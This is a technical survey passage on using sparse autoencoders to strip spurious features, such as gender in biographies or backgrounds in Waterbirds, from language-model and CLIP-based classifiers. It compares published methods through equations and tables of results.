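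SAEBench compares more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, mostly on the language model Gemma-2-2B. Its test of spurious correlation removal uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the spurious attribute, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, such as books versus CDs and vinyl, with review sentiment as the spurious attribute. The main results come from ablating 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect.

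The original design, with ReLU and an L1 penalty, scored lowest. Designs that keep only the largest latents did better, and Matryoshka SAEs did best, even though they reconstruct the activations slightly less accurately than some other designs. A Matryoshka SAE learns general and specific latents at the same time by training nested groups of latents that must each reconstruct the activations on their own. Karvonen and colleagues report a 30–40% advantage for such hierarchical designs on the clearest measures, including this one. The advantage did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because this smaller model represents professions and demographic attributes less clearly.

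For most SAE designs, removal scores fell as the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, but Matryoshka SAEs generally improved. Among SAEs that another group had trained on Gemma models, scores also fell as the number of latents rose from 16,000 to a million.

One likely cause is feature splitting. A small SAE might have one latent for language about women, whereas a large one might have separate latents for "she", for female first names and for words such as "actress". Ablating twenty latents then removes less of the concept. Another likely cause is feature absorption, where a specific latent takes over part of a general one. If an SAE has a latent for "mother", the sparsity objective favors keeping the general latent for women off on that word. Ablating the general latent would then miss the gender information in "mother", and the latent's description wouldn't show this exception.

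Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of ablated latents from 5 to 500 to test whether the decline with size arose only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE. The decline persisted for most designs. The ReLU design improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents but remained the weakest.

Moderate values of $L_0$, the number of latents active at once, did best on this task. Values of about 50 to 150 were a reasonable compromise across all the measures in SAEBench. With too few active latents, each one may have to combine several concepts.

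### Ensembles and aligned training

In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested whether several SAEs could isolate gender better than one. They combined eight SAEs in two ways. In naive bagging, the SAEs differ only in their random initial weights, and the ensemble averages their reconstructions. In boosting, each SAE learns to reconstruct the error left by the earlier ones. They compared each ensemble with a single SAE that had as many latents as the whole ensemble. The table gives removal scores on Pythia-70M with 20 latents ablated, and 95% confidence intervals over five runs.

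| Professions | One larger SAE | Naive bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, nurse | 0.047 ± 0.014 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.066 ± 0.016 |
| Architect, journalist | 0.006 ± 0.005 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.013 ± 0.011 |
| Surgeon, psychologist | 0.037 ± 0.009 | 0.014 ± 0.002 | 0.045 ± 0.014 |
| Attorney, teacher | 0.021 ± 0.007 | 0.003 ± 0.005 | 0.029 ± 0.003 |

Boosting had the highest average for every pair, but its confidence interval always overlaps with the larger SAE's. Naive bagging did worst, probably because the eight SAEs learned similar latents. If each has its own latent for "she", removing that concept takes eight of the 20 ablations.

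All these scores are very small. With the accuracies that Marks and colleagues measured, a score of 0.066 would mean an improvement of about two percentage points, whereas SHIFT gained almost 27 points on the same language model and the same two professions. SHIFT ablated 55 latents from SAEs throughout the model, while Gadgil and colleagues ablated 20 latents at one layer and used the ReLU design that did worst in SAEBench. A single SAE can do much better, as Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 with one that keeps only the largest latents.

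Another change concerns how the two halves of a latent fit together. The encoder weights $e_j$ determine when latent $j$ is active, and the decoder column $d_j$ determines what an ablation removes. Nothing in the usual loss forces them to agree. If they are nearly perpendicular, a latent could respond to female pronouns while its ablation removes something else. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found many such poorly matched latents in existing SAEs. They prevent them by computing the encoder weights from freely trained parameters $a_j$:

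$$e_j=a_j+\frac{1-a_j\cdot d_j}{\lVert d_j\rVert^2}\,d_j.$$

Multiplying both sides by $d_j$ shows that $e_j\cdot d_j=1$ for every latent, whatever the value of $a_j$.

With 65,000 latents, aligned training gave higher removal scores than standard training on Pythia-160M at every level of sparsity. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training was slightly better up to an $L_0$ of about 110, and aligned training was better above that, by a growing margin. A higher $L_0$ means more active latents, so alignment helped more on Gemma when the SAE was less selective. This is the opposite of Brzozowski and Chung's suggestion that alignment helps more when the SAE has to be more selective about which latents it activates.

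### Linear concept erasure

Once gender labels are available, there is a way to remove gender from the activations without an SAE. Linear concept erasure looks for a linear change to the activations after which no linear classifier can recover the concept. In a simple version, let $\delta$ be the difference between the average activations for women and for men. Subtracting the component along $\delta$,

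$$h'=h-\frac{\delta\cdot h}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}\,\delta,$$

makes the two averages equal, since their difference becomes $\delta-\delta=0$. A linear classifier trained on $h'$ then has no difference in averages to exploit, and it can't achieve a lower loss in predicting gender than by giving everyone the same prediction. LEACE, a widely used method from 2023, computes the erasure that meets this condition with the smallest average change to the activations.

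The guarantee from linear erasure covers the whole activation vector, including the part that an SAE fails to reconstruct. Ablating 20 latents offers no such guarantee, because other latents and the error term may still carry information about gender. A nonlinear classifier could still recover gender after linear erasure if the two groups' activations differed in more than their averages.

On biased data, erasure creates the same conflict as a strict independence penalty. If the data contain only male professors and female nurses, $\delta$ is also the difference between the professions, so erasure removes everything a linear classifier could use to tell them apart. Erasure must be fitted on data that also include female professors or male nurses. Marks and colleagues make this point about concept editing in general. SHIFT avoids the problem because a person supplies the information missing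 from the data, namely that pronouns are irrelevant to a profession.

No published study appears to compare SAE ablation directly with LEACE on this task. Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with a neuron-based version and with concept bottleneck probing, which trains a classifier on the similarity between a text's representation and a list of concepts. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) list LEACE among the existing methods but say that they do not aim to improve on the state of the art in concept erasure. The benchmark would make the comparison easy, since LEACE could use the same gender labels that are used to select the latents, and its results could be scored with the same formula.

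### Penalising unintended latents during training

Instead of editing a finished classifier, one can discourage it from using irrelevant latents in the first place. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Regularization with Sparse Autoencoders for Controllable LLM-based Classification*, do this for classifiers trained on a language model's embeddings:

1. Train an SAE on general text.
2. Train it further on text from the task. Latents that never become active on this text learn to reconstruct what the other latents miss.
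3. Collect the passages that activate each latent most, and have a language model judge from them whether the latent is irrelevant to the task, following guidelines written by a person.
4. Train the classifier with an added penalty on the similarity between its weights and the directions of the irrelevant latents.

For a linear classifier with weights $w$, moving an activation a distance $t$ along direction $d_j$ changes the output by $t\,(w\cdot d_j)$, which is zero if $w$ and $d_j$ are perpendicular. The penalty thus works like SITAR's penalty on the classifier's slope, but it is applied based on a language model's interpretation of the latents, whereas SITAR uses the correlation with the label. A core feature can therefore go unpenalized even if it strongly predicts the label.

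Wu and colleagues argue that deleting an irrelevant feature is not enough, because other features can reveal it. For example, a job recommender without access to gender could still infer it from the name Alice. Their penalty can help if the related directions overlap. Suppose the directions for gender and for female first names have length 1 and a dot product of 0.6. A classifier with weights of length 1 that are perpendicular to the gender direction can still have a slope of up to $\sqrt{1-0.6^2}=0.8$ along the name direction. Penalizing gender alone therefore limits the use of names only slightly. The language model would have to mark the name latent as irrelevant too to rule it out.

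The experiments covered three tasks: detecting toxic requests to a chatbot, predicting which chatbot responses people prefer, and diagnosing diseases from text. Wu and colleagues report that the penalty improved the classifiers' generalisation. These tasks lack a single known shortcut like gender in the biographies, so better generalisation does not show which spurious features the classifiers stopped using. Regularisation can also improve generalisation for other reasons. Penalising an equal number of randomly chosen latents would help to show how much of the improvement came from removing spurious features.

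### Do latents make better classifiers than raw activations?

If SAE latents correspond to real concepts, a classifier built on a few of them might generalise better than one built on the raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 two-class tasks, mainly with the language model Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they selected the latents whose average values differed most between the classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

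In their main test, they chose whichever method did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, but including SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes brought no meaningful gain when training data were scarce or one class was rare. With randomly flipped labels, logistic regression on the raw activations did better than an SAE probe in a direct comparison.

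The experiments most relevant to shortcuts used eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts. In some tasks, the test texts were translated into another language. In others, people's names were altered or historical figures were replaced with cartoon characters. Logistic regression on the raw activations generally did better than the SAE probe on these tasks as well.

One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On French text its AUC was 0.64, close to the 0.5 of random guessing. The latent responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room, so it was too narrow, though not a shortcut in the usual sense. A similar problem could affect SHIFT, because a classifier left with 12 relevant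 latents depends on how broadly those latents represent the profession.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tried to remove spurious latents from the SAE probes. For three of the shifted tasks, one language model described the top eight latents and another ranked them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised AUC by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a task of judging whether a text answers a question. The result for the third task is hard to interpret, because they report a rise of 0.077 after pruning but conclude that the task needs all eight latents. The shift had lowered AUC by much more than pruning raised it, so they conclude that spurious latents were not the main reason SAE probes generalised poorly.

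Sparse autoencoders helped Kantamneni and colleagues discover a shortcut in a dataset of human and AI-generated text. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. AI-generated texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts in a space. But an ordinary probe could reveal the same problem. When the researchers applied their logistic regression to 2.8 million words and word fragments of general text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

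The result was more favourable on another dataset, which labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of its labels. On those examples, a single SAE latent agreed with the vote more often than a probe with 128 latents, which did considerably better than logistic regression on raw activations. All three had about the same accuracy on the whole test set. The single latent may have agreed with the vote most often because it has little capacity to learn the errors in the labels.

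Part of the earlier enthusiasm for SAE probes came from comparing them with weak baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues gave SAE probes the highest value of each latent across the text. These probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks, but on only 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text. Another group had found that SAE probes beat ordinary ones on safety-related tasks, but its ordinary probes also used only a single token.

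In defense of SAEs, Kantamneni and colleagues note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that better SAE probes might still outperform competing methods. Newer SAE designs tended to do slightly better in their tests, but the trend was not statistically significant. They also point out that even a perfect list of a model's concepts might offer only a small advantage over logistic regression, which can combine the raw activations in any proportion.

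The more important reply for spurious correlations is that the probing experiments test whether latents help to detect a concept, while SHIFT uses them to split an existing classifier into parts. A linear probe trained on male professors and female nurses combines gender and profession in one direction. The inputs it responds to most strongly might reveal that it uses gender, but it has no separate gender component to delete. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that this ability to split a classifier is a theoretical advantage of SAEs. They count SHIFT among the promising results, but caution that it studies only one example in detail.

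## Removing spurious features from image classifiers with sparse autoencoders

Ablating SAE latents can also remove information about a background or a coloured patch from an image classifier's activations. As in language models, the case for using an SAE instead of deleting neurons depends on how much individual neurons mix the spurious feature with other features.

### Where image networks encode a shortcut

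In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) searched networks trained on Waterbirds and on skin photographs from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) for neurons that respond only to the spurious feature. The ISIC networks classify lesions as benign or malignant, and the spurious feature is a coloured patch next to the lesion. In the training set, 47% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones show a patch, so they inserted patches into malignant images for testing.

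They gave each neuron in the last hidden layer a spurious score. For image $j$, a Grad-CAM heatmap marks the region that neuron $i$ responds to. After thresholding, this gives a map $b_{ij}$ of ones and zeros. A second map $m_j$ marks the patch or the background. The score is the average overlap over $N$ images:

$$s_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}},$$

where the inner sums run over pixels and $\odot$ multiplies the maps pixel by pixel. A neuron that looked at random places would score the share of the image that the spurious region covers. This share is much larger for a Waterbirds background than for a patch, so scores from the two datasets are not comparable.

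In ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, the ISIC scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some neurons responded almost only to the patch and others almost only to the lesion, but many switched between the two from image to image. Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%, so most of the shortcut's influence must have passed through neurons that also respond to other things.

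Le and colleagues found no comparable set of patch neurons in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. This type of network divides an image into small squares and passes information between them through units called attention heads. The neurons in ViT-B/16 responded to more scattered regions, and the average score on ISIC was 0.23, compared with 0.40 for ResNet-18. Some attention heads linked squares showing the lesion to squares showing the coloured patch, which suggests that the network encodes the two jointly.

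Deeper in the network, removing the shortcut also removed core information. Le and colleagues froze the weights of ResNet-18 and learned which 80% of them to switch off, using training data that excluded benign images with a patch. The patch then hardly affected accuracy within either class. But accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%, and Le and colleagues conclude that the removed connections also helped to recognise malignant lesions.

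### Muting latents that correlate with the shortcut

An SAE might separate features that share neurons. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), apply one to a finished classifier without changing any of the classifier's weights:

1. Collect the activations of the last hidden layer for all training images.
2. Train an SAE on these activations with an L1 penalty.
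3. Encode a small set of images that have labels for the spurious feature, and correlate each latent with the presence of that feature.
4. Set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero, which they call muting.
5. Decode the remaining latents and pass the reconstruction to the classifier's original final layer.

The selection score for latent $j$ is $\rho_j=\mathrm{corr}(u_j,s)$, where $u_j$ is the latent's value and $s$ is 1 for images with the spurious feature and 0 for the others. SITAR instead scores a dimension by its correlation with the class label, so it can misidentify a core feature as spurious.

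If the labelled images were as biased as the Waterbirds training set, this method would probably mute a latent that recognised waterbirds perfectly, because the latent would have a correlation of 0.87 with the water background. Ahsan and colleagues use the same number of images from each of the four groups, which brings that correlation to zero. Images from a single class also work, because the type of bird then stays the same while the background varies.

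The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 and 200 labelled images per group. In the ISIC version used in these experiments, 50% of the benign images and 0.5% of the malignant ones have patches, which Ahsan and colleagues describe as bandages.

| Dataset and network | Original | Muting, 25 | Last-layer retraining, 25 | Muting, 200 | Last-layer retraining, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
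| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 58.9 | 66.1 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 57.0 |

Muting's advantage is clearest on ISIC with ResNet-50 and few labels. In that setting, last-layer retraining has to fit about 2,000 weights to 100 images and performs worse than the original network, while muting uses the labels only to rank latents. Muting's lead shrinks with more labels, from 54.3 points at 25 images per group to 16.2 at 100 and 1.8 at 200. The test set has only 100 images per group, so 1.8 points is about two images.

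Muting also worked with ResNet-50 when all the labelled images came from one class. On ISIC, muting with fifty benign images, half of them with a patch, gave a worst-group accuracy of 74.3%. This is useful in medicine, where malignant images with a patch may be too rare to collect.

The method did much worse with AlexNet, an older convolutional network. On Waterbirds, last-layer retraining beat it at every label count, and training on equally sized groups reached 72.1% with 200 images per group. Ahsan and colleagues suggest that results stay constant across label counts when specific latents clearly encode the shortcut, as on ISIC with ResNet-50.

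Sampling error is consistent with this explanation. With 100 labelled images, the correlation between an unrelated latent and the shortcut has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so among several thousand such latents, a few will have correlations above 0.3 by chance. A latent that tracks the patch loosely can rank below these, although one that tracks it closely will still rank above them. More labels would then help, and muting on AlexNet did improve when the number of images per group increased from 25 to 100.

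The comparison with the original network does not separate the effect of removing the shortcut from the effect of compressing the activations. Muting passes every activation through the SAE, which loses some information even if no latent is muted, and the table does not include results for an SAE without muting.

### Muting up to 70% of the latents

Ahsan and colleagues also varied the share of latents they muted for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Average and worst-group accuracy rose sharply at first, then stayed level until they had muted over 70%. They take this as evidence that the SAE stably separates shortcut features from core features, and they point out that choosing the percentage therefore doesn't require a validation set.

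Clean separation would explain why accuracy rises early, but not why it then stays level. Between 1% and 70%, the procedure removes most of the representation, including many latents that have little to do with the background. For accuracy to stay the same, those latents must be inactive, irrelevant to the type of bird, or redundant with other latents. An L1 penalty can leave many latents almost never active, and muting them has almost no effect.

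The original neurons are similarly redundant without an SAE. Le and colleagues found that last-layer retraining set 80% of ResNet-18's final weights on ISIC to zero while worst-group accuracy rose to 71%. The average spurious score of the remaining neurons fell only from 0.40 to 0.39. A two-class task needs only a small part of the last hidden layer, so a network can lose most of that layer and still contain the shortcut.

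The plateau therefore shows that the exact percentage hardly matters in this case, but it is weak evidence of clean separation. Stronger evidence would come from muting the same number of random active latents, to measure redundancy, and from training a linear classifier to predict the background from the unmuted latents, to see how much of the shortcut remains.

### Zeroing latents inside CLIP

CLIP can classify images without training on the task. It converts the image and a description of each class into vectors called embeddings, and picks the description whose embedding is closest to the image's. Because this method has no final layer to retrain, editing the image representation is an obvious alternative.

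Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of CLIP's image encoder, mostly on general photographs, with 49,152 latents each. They split the training images by the spurious attribute $a$ and selected latents whose average value is higher by at least $\tau$ when the attribute is present:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_j\mid a=1]>\mathbb{E}[u_j\mid a=0]+\tau.$$

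They set these latents to zero, one layer at a time, and chose $\tau$ using each group's accuracy on validation images. The method thus needs attribute labels for the training set and group labels for validation. In a strict version, $\tau$ had to give the best overall and worst-group accuracy. A relaxed version allowed accuracy on other groups to fall by up to four points.

The CelebA task was the reverse of the usual one. CLIP had to predict gender, and blond hair was the spurious attribute.

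| Intervention | CelebA, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8 | 22.4 |
| Neurons, strict | 78.9 | 22.4 |
| SAE latents, strict | 81.1 | 24.6 |
| Neurons, relaxed | 80.6 | 22.4 |
| SAE latents, relaxed | 86.7 | 36.6 |

Each figure is the best result across all layers and, for latents, across several SAEs, so it is somewhat optimistic. If the worst group on CelebA was the 180 blond men in the test set, the strict version corrected the classification of 6 photographs and the relaxed version corrected 16. Zeroing random latents had almost no effect, so the choice of latents mattered. On Waterbirds, the classifier misclassified almost two-thirds of the worst group even with the relaxed version.

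Selecting latents on biased data could limit the gains. About 94% of the blond people in CelebA's usual training set are women, so a latent for female faces also has a higher average activation on blond people. That latent is a core feature in this task, but a low threshold would delete it along with the latents for hair.

The best layers were in the middle and later parts of the network for CelebA, and earlier for Waterbirds. Joseph and colleagues suggest that scattered features such as backgrounds are easier to remove before the network mixes them with other features. This agrees with the mixing that Le and colleagues saw in a vision transformer, but two datasets are too few to establish a rule.

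The same technique did better against typographic attacks, where a misleading word written on an image leads CLIP to classify the image by the word instead of the object. To find the relevant latents, Joseph and colleagues added text to ordinary photographs, which provided attribute labels without manual work. Ablating 495 latents raised accuracy on three sets of attacked images from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points.

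### DIAL and the labels it avoids

Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, go further and use no labelled images at all. Their method, DIAL, works on CLIP's final image embeddings:

1. Classify all images with CLIP and treat its predictions as provisional labels.
2. Flag an image if its embedding lies closer to the centre of another class, or if its nearest neighbours mostly have a different provisional label.
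3. Use CLIP again to divide the images by the spurious attribute, for example with the description "a photo of a male".
4. Score each SAE latent, and keep the highest-scoring latents that together make up a share $\alpha$ of the total score.
5. Remove the directions of these latents from the flagged images only.

The score is similar to SAEBench's, but it compares a latent's decoder direction with the embedding of the attribute's description, so it doesn't require training a gender probe. In tests on four datasets, the difference in averages alone worked about as well as the full score.

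For the removal, DIAL weights the selected directions by how well they agree with their average and drops those with the lowest weights. It then computes a matrix $Q$ whose columns are perpendicular, have length 1 and span the remaining directions. The edited embedding is

$$\hat h'=\hat h-\lambda QQ^\top\hat h,$$

where $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. A search picks settings such as $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ so that the flagged embeddings end up about equally close to the two attribute descriptions, such as "male" and "female".

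A variant called DIAL+ doesn't need attribute names. It keeps the latents whose removal most often changes CLIP's prediction on the flagged images. This rule selects influential latents but doesn't distinguish shortcuts from core features.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. The last column shows results for the best competing method that also works without labels, additional data or a language model. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are a smaller and a larger version of CLIP, and the medical results use a biomedical version.

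| Dataset and model | Original | DIAL | DIAL+ | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4 | 85.2 | 85.2 | 77.7 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 64.2 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4 | 52.8 | 42.3 | 60.3 |
| FMoW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1 | 19.9 | 19.2 | 19.5 |
| ISIC | 42.2 | 68.4 | 65.5 | 41.4 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 44.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 44.8 |

The gains on CelebA, ISIC and Waterbirds with the larger model are substantial. On COVID-19, the difference between 44.8% and 48.3% could come from a single X-ray, because those figures match 13 and 14 correct answers out of 29. On Waterbirds with the smaller model, DIAL+ barely improved on the original, and a competing method that averages text descriptions over different backgrounds beat both versions.

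DIAL's claim to be label-free holds for individual images, since neither the selection nor the removal uses their class or attribute labels. But the standard version still requires someone to know and name the spurious attributes. The search ranges for the settings also differ between datasets, and Yalavarthi and colleagues give no label-free rule for choosing them.

DIAL is described as needing no training or additional data, but this is true only if an SAE already exists. The experiments on ordinary photographs used existing SAEs trained on a large captioned collection, but those on medical datasets involved training new ones on PMC-15M, a collection of biomedical images. With an SAE trained only on the roughly 4,600 Waterbirds training images, worst-group accuracy was 49.3%, compared with 68.7% with the existing SAE.

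Flagging is essential on Waterbirds. Removing the background directions from every image gave the larger model a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%, compared with 69.2% when removing them from only the flagged images. The removal therefore seems to harm images that CLIP would otherwise classify correctly.

### Select-and-Project and encoder directions

Because a latent's encoder and decoder directions can differ, the choice between them affects what a projection removes. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that the encoder weights are the better guide to what should be removed. Their method, Select-and-Project, removes gender from CLIP embeddings in three steps:

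1. Rank the latents by the Wasserstein distance between their values on images of men and of women, before the activation function, and keep the top 16.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts gender from these 16 values. Use its weights $w_j$ to combine the encoder directions $e_j$ into a single vector, $v=\sum_j w_je_j$.
3. Remove the component of every embedding along $v$, as simple linear concept erasure does along the difference between two group averages.

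The logistic regression from step 2 then gives everyone the same prediction. A different linear classifier might still recover gender. The method needs no hair-colour labels, but it does need gender labels for a reference set, which was half of the data in these experiments.

On CelebA, Bărbălau and colleagues retrieved the 500 images that best matched a description and used the KL divergence to measure how far the images' gender mix deviated from that of the whole dataset. They did not report worst-group accuracy, but they measured the AUC for hair colour in the worst group to see whether useful information survived.

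| What is removed | Gender imbalance (KL) | Worst-group AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| The 16 latents, by zeroing | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| The 16 decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| The 16 encoder directions | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| One combined decoder direction | 0.099 | 0.752 |
| One combined encoder direction | 0.079 | 0.752 |
| One direction fitted to the whole embedding | 0.146 | 0.754 |

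Removing all 16 encoder directions reduced the gender imbalance by 69% but made hair colour much harder to predict. Using the combined direction kept hair colour predictable but reduced the imbalance by only 30%. Bărbălau and colleagues report an improvement of up to 3.2 times over conventional use of SAEs, but the baseline for that figure is zeroing latents chosen by a linear probe, which more than doubled the original imbalance, to 0.260. Compared with the zeroing result in the table, the combined direction removes less of the imbalance but avoids most of the damage to hair-colour prediction.

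The experiment in the last row of the table is the closest to a comparison with linear concept erasure. Removing a direction found by logistic regression on the whole embedding increased the imbalance, even though the regression used the same gender labels. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that restricting the direction to 16 selected latents keeps it from including features that merely correlate with gender.

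That protection depends on which latents are selected. In CelebA's usual training set, about 24% of the women and 2% of the men have blond hair, so a latent for blond hair also differs between men and women and could be among the 16. They also tested gender debiasing on FairFace, a dataset balanced across demographic groups, where a linear probe selected slightly better latents than the Wasserstein distance did. FairFace has no hair-colour labels, so they could not use it to check whether the method also removed information about hair colour.

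### Zeroing compared with projecting

Zeroing a latent subtracts only what that latent contributes to the activation on a given image. Projecting out its direction removes everything along that direction, including contributions from other latents. For a decoder direction $d_j$ of length 1,

$$h'_{\text{zero}}=h-u_jd_j,\qquad h'_{\text{proj}}=h-(d_j\cdot h)\,d_j.$$

Suppose $d_1$ is the direction for water, $d_2$ is another direction, both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. If both latents have the value 1, then $h=d_1+d_2$. Zeroing the water latent leaves $d_2$, which still has a component of 0.6 along $d_1$. Projecting out $d_1$ instead leaves $d_2-0.6d_1$, which has length 0.8 and no component along $d_1$.

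Projection removes more of the shortcut if the other latent represents a shoreline, but it removes part of the core feature if that latent represents webbed feet. That loss occurs even in images with land backgrounds, where the water latent is zero and zeroing it would change nothing. This may be one reason DIAL does better when it edits only some of the images.

Yalavarthi and colleagues found projection much more effective than zeroing on CelebA, Waterbirds and FMoW. They suggest that projection also removes spurious latents missed during selection, but acknowledge that it can affect nearby core features. On CelebA, Bărbălau and colleagues likewise found that projection preserved more information about hair colour than zeroing did.

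Projection alone does not help when one latent combines core and spurious content. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that their SAE has no pure latent for "male", only latents for "human and male" and "human and female". Let $p$ be a direction for human features such as hair, and $g$ a direction for gender, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. The two latents then point along

$$d_m=\frac{p+g}{\sqrt2},\qquad d_f=\frac{p-g}{\sqrt2}.$$

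Projecting out both the male and female latent directions, $d_m$ and $d_f$, removes the human component $p$ as well as the gender component $g$. Zeroing both latents also removes the human component of whichever one is active. Because $d_m-d_f=\sqrt2\,g$, projecting out the difference removes only gender. The combined direction in Select-and-Project works this way because the logistic regression gives the two latents weights of opposite sign.

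This solution requires a second latent with the same core content and the opposite spurious content. If an SAE has a latent for waterbirds on water but none for waterbirds on land, there is no second latent with which to compute the difference. In biased data, the minority groups are rare combinations of core and spurious content, so they are unlikely to get their own latents.

Reconstruction error is a separate problem. Ahsan and colleagues pass the SAE's reconstruction to the final layer, and DIAL also edits the reconstruction, so both methods can lose details that the SAE failed to encode. Select-and-Project avoids this loss by editing the original embedding. Its zeroing baseline also subtracts only the selected latents from that embedding, so reconstruction error cannot explain why the AUC for hair colour fell to 0.528.

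Yalavarthi and colleagues tested DIAL with three SAEs that differ in reconstruction loss:

| Reconstruction loss on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 72.0 | 41.5 |
| 0.075 | 75.2 | 49.3 |
| 0.019 | 82.0 | 68.5 |

CLIP without DIAL has an average accuracy of 83.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 31.9%, so the worst SAE lowered average accuracy by almost 12 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy stayed between 84.4% and 84.7%, even with a reconstruction loss of 0.44. Reconstruction probably loses fine details of the bird more easily than hair colour. However, the SAEs also seem to differ in design and training data, since the first two Waterbirds results match those for another type of SAE and for the one trained on Waterbirds alone. Reconstruction loss may therefore explain only part of the difference.

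### Limiting new latents during fine-tuning

An SAE can also constrain how a model changes during training. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, start from the observation that fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset often makes it less accurate on others. Their method, SAE-FT, trains an SAE on the original model's image representations, freezes it, and adds a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

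$$\lambda_1\lVert\Delta r-W_{\mathrm{dec}}\Delta u\rVert^2+\lambda_2\,\frac1m\sum_{j:\,u_j^{0}=0}|u_j|.$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in an image's representation since fine-tuning began, $\Delta u$ is the change in its $m$ latents, and $u_j^0$ is the original value of latent $j$. The first term penalises changes that the SAE cannot express. The second penalises changes only in latents that were inactive on this image in the original model. The finished classifier doesn't use the SAE.

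Morelli and colleagues tested SAE-FT on distribution shifts rather than on benchmarks built around a known shortcut, such as Waterbirds and CelebA. They fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on four variants of it, including drawings and unusually difficult photographs. They also used FMoW and iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from camera traps. The L2 baseline penalises the squared change in the representation and needs no SAE.

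| Method | ImageNet | Four ImageNet variants, average | iWildCam, shifted (F1) | FMoW, shifted, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tuning with L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 | 42.8 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 | 42.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from keeping the representation close to the original, which the L2 penalty also does. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's further gain marginal. SAE-FT was clearly ahead only on iWildCam, where its results varied by 1.6 points between runs. It was also sensitive to the SAE. Doubling the number of active latents from 16 to 32 without adjusting the penalties lowered accuracy on the drawings and other renditions in one ImageNet variant from 78.5% to 72.0%.

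There is little reason to expect the penalty to protect against a shortcut that CLIP already encodes. If a latent for water is active on a lake photograph before fine-tuning, the classifier can strengthen it without penalty because the latent isn't new. Discouraging the Waterbirds shortcut would also require penalising increases in background latents, and identifying those latents again requires attribute labels or human judgement.

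## How autoencoder methods compare with reweighting, retraining and other remedies

### Why published scores cannot simply be ranked

The same method can get very different scores on the same dataset. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, applied last-layer retraining to features from CLIP and from SigLIP 2, a newer model that also matches images with text. Roder and Schweighofer applied it to ResNet-50 features, with and without the minority groups. The table compares their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds with those of two studies from earlier sections.

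| Study | Setting for last-layer retraining | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zaazou and Thomas | SigLIP 2 features | 92.2 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP features | 91.3 |
| Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50 features | 90.7 |
| Ahsan and colleagues | ResNet-50 features, 25 labelled images per group | 78.4 |
| Ahsan and colleagues | AlexNet features, 25 labelled images per group | 58.4 |
| Liu and colleagues (SupER) | Minority groups missing | 48.2 |
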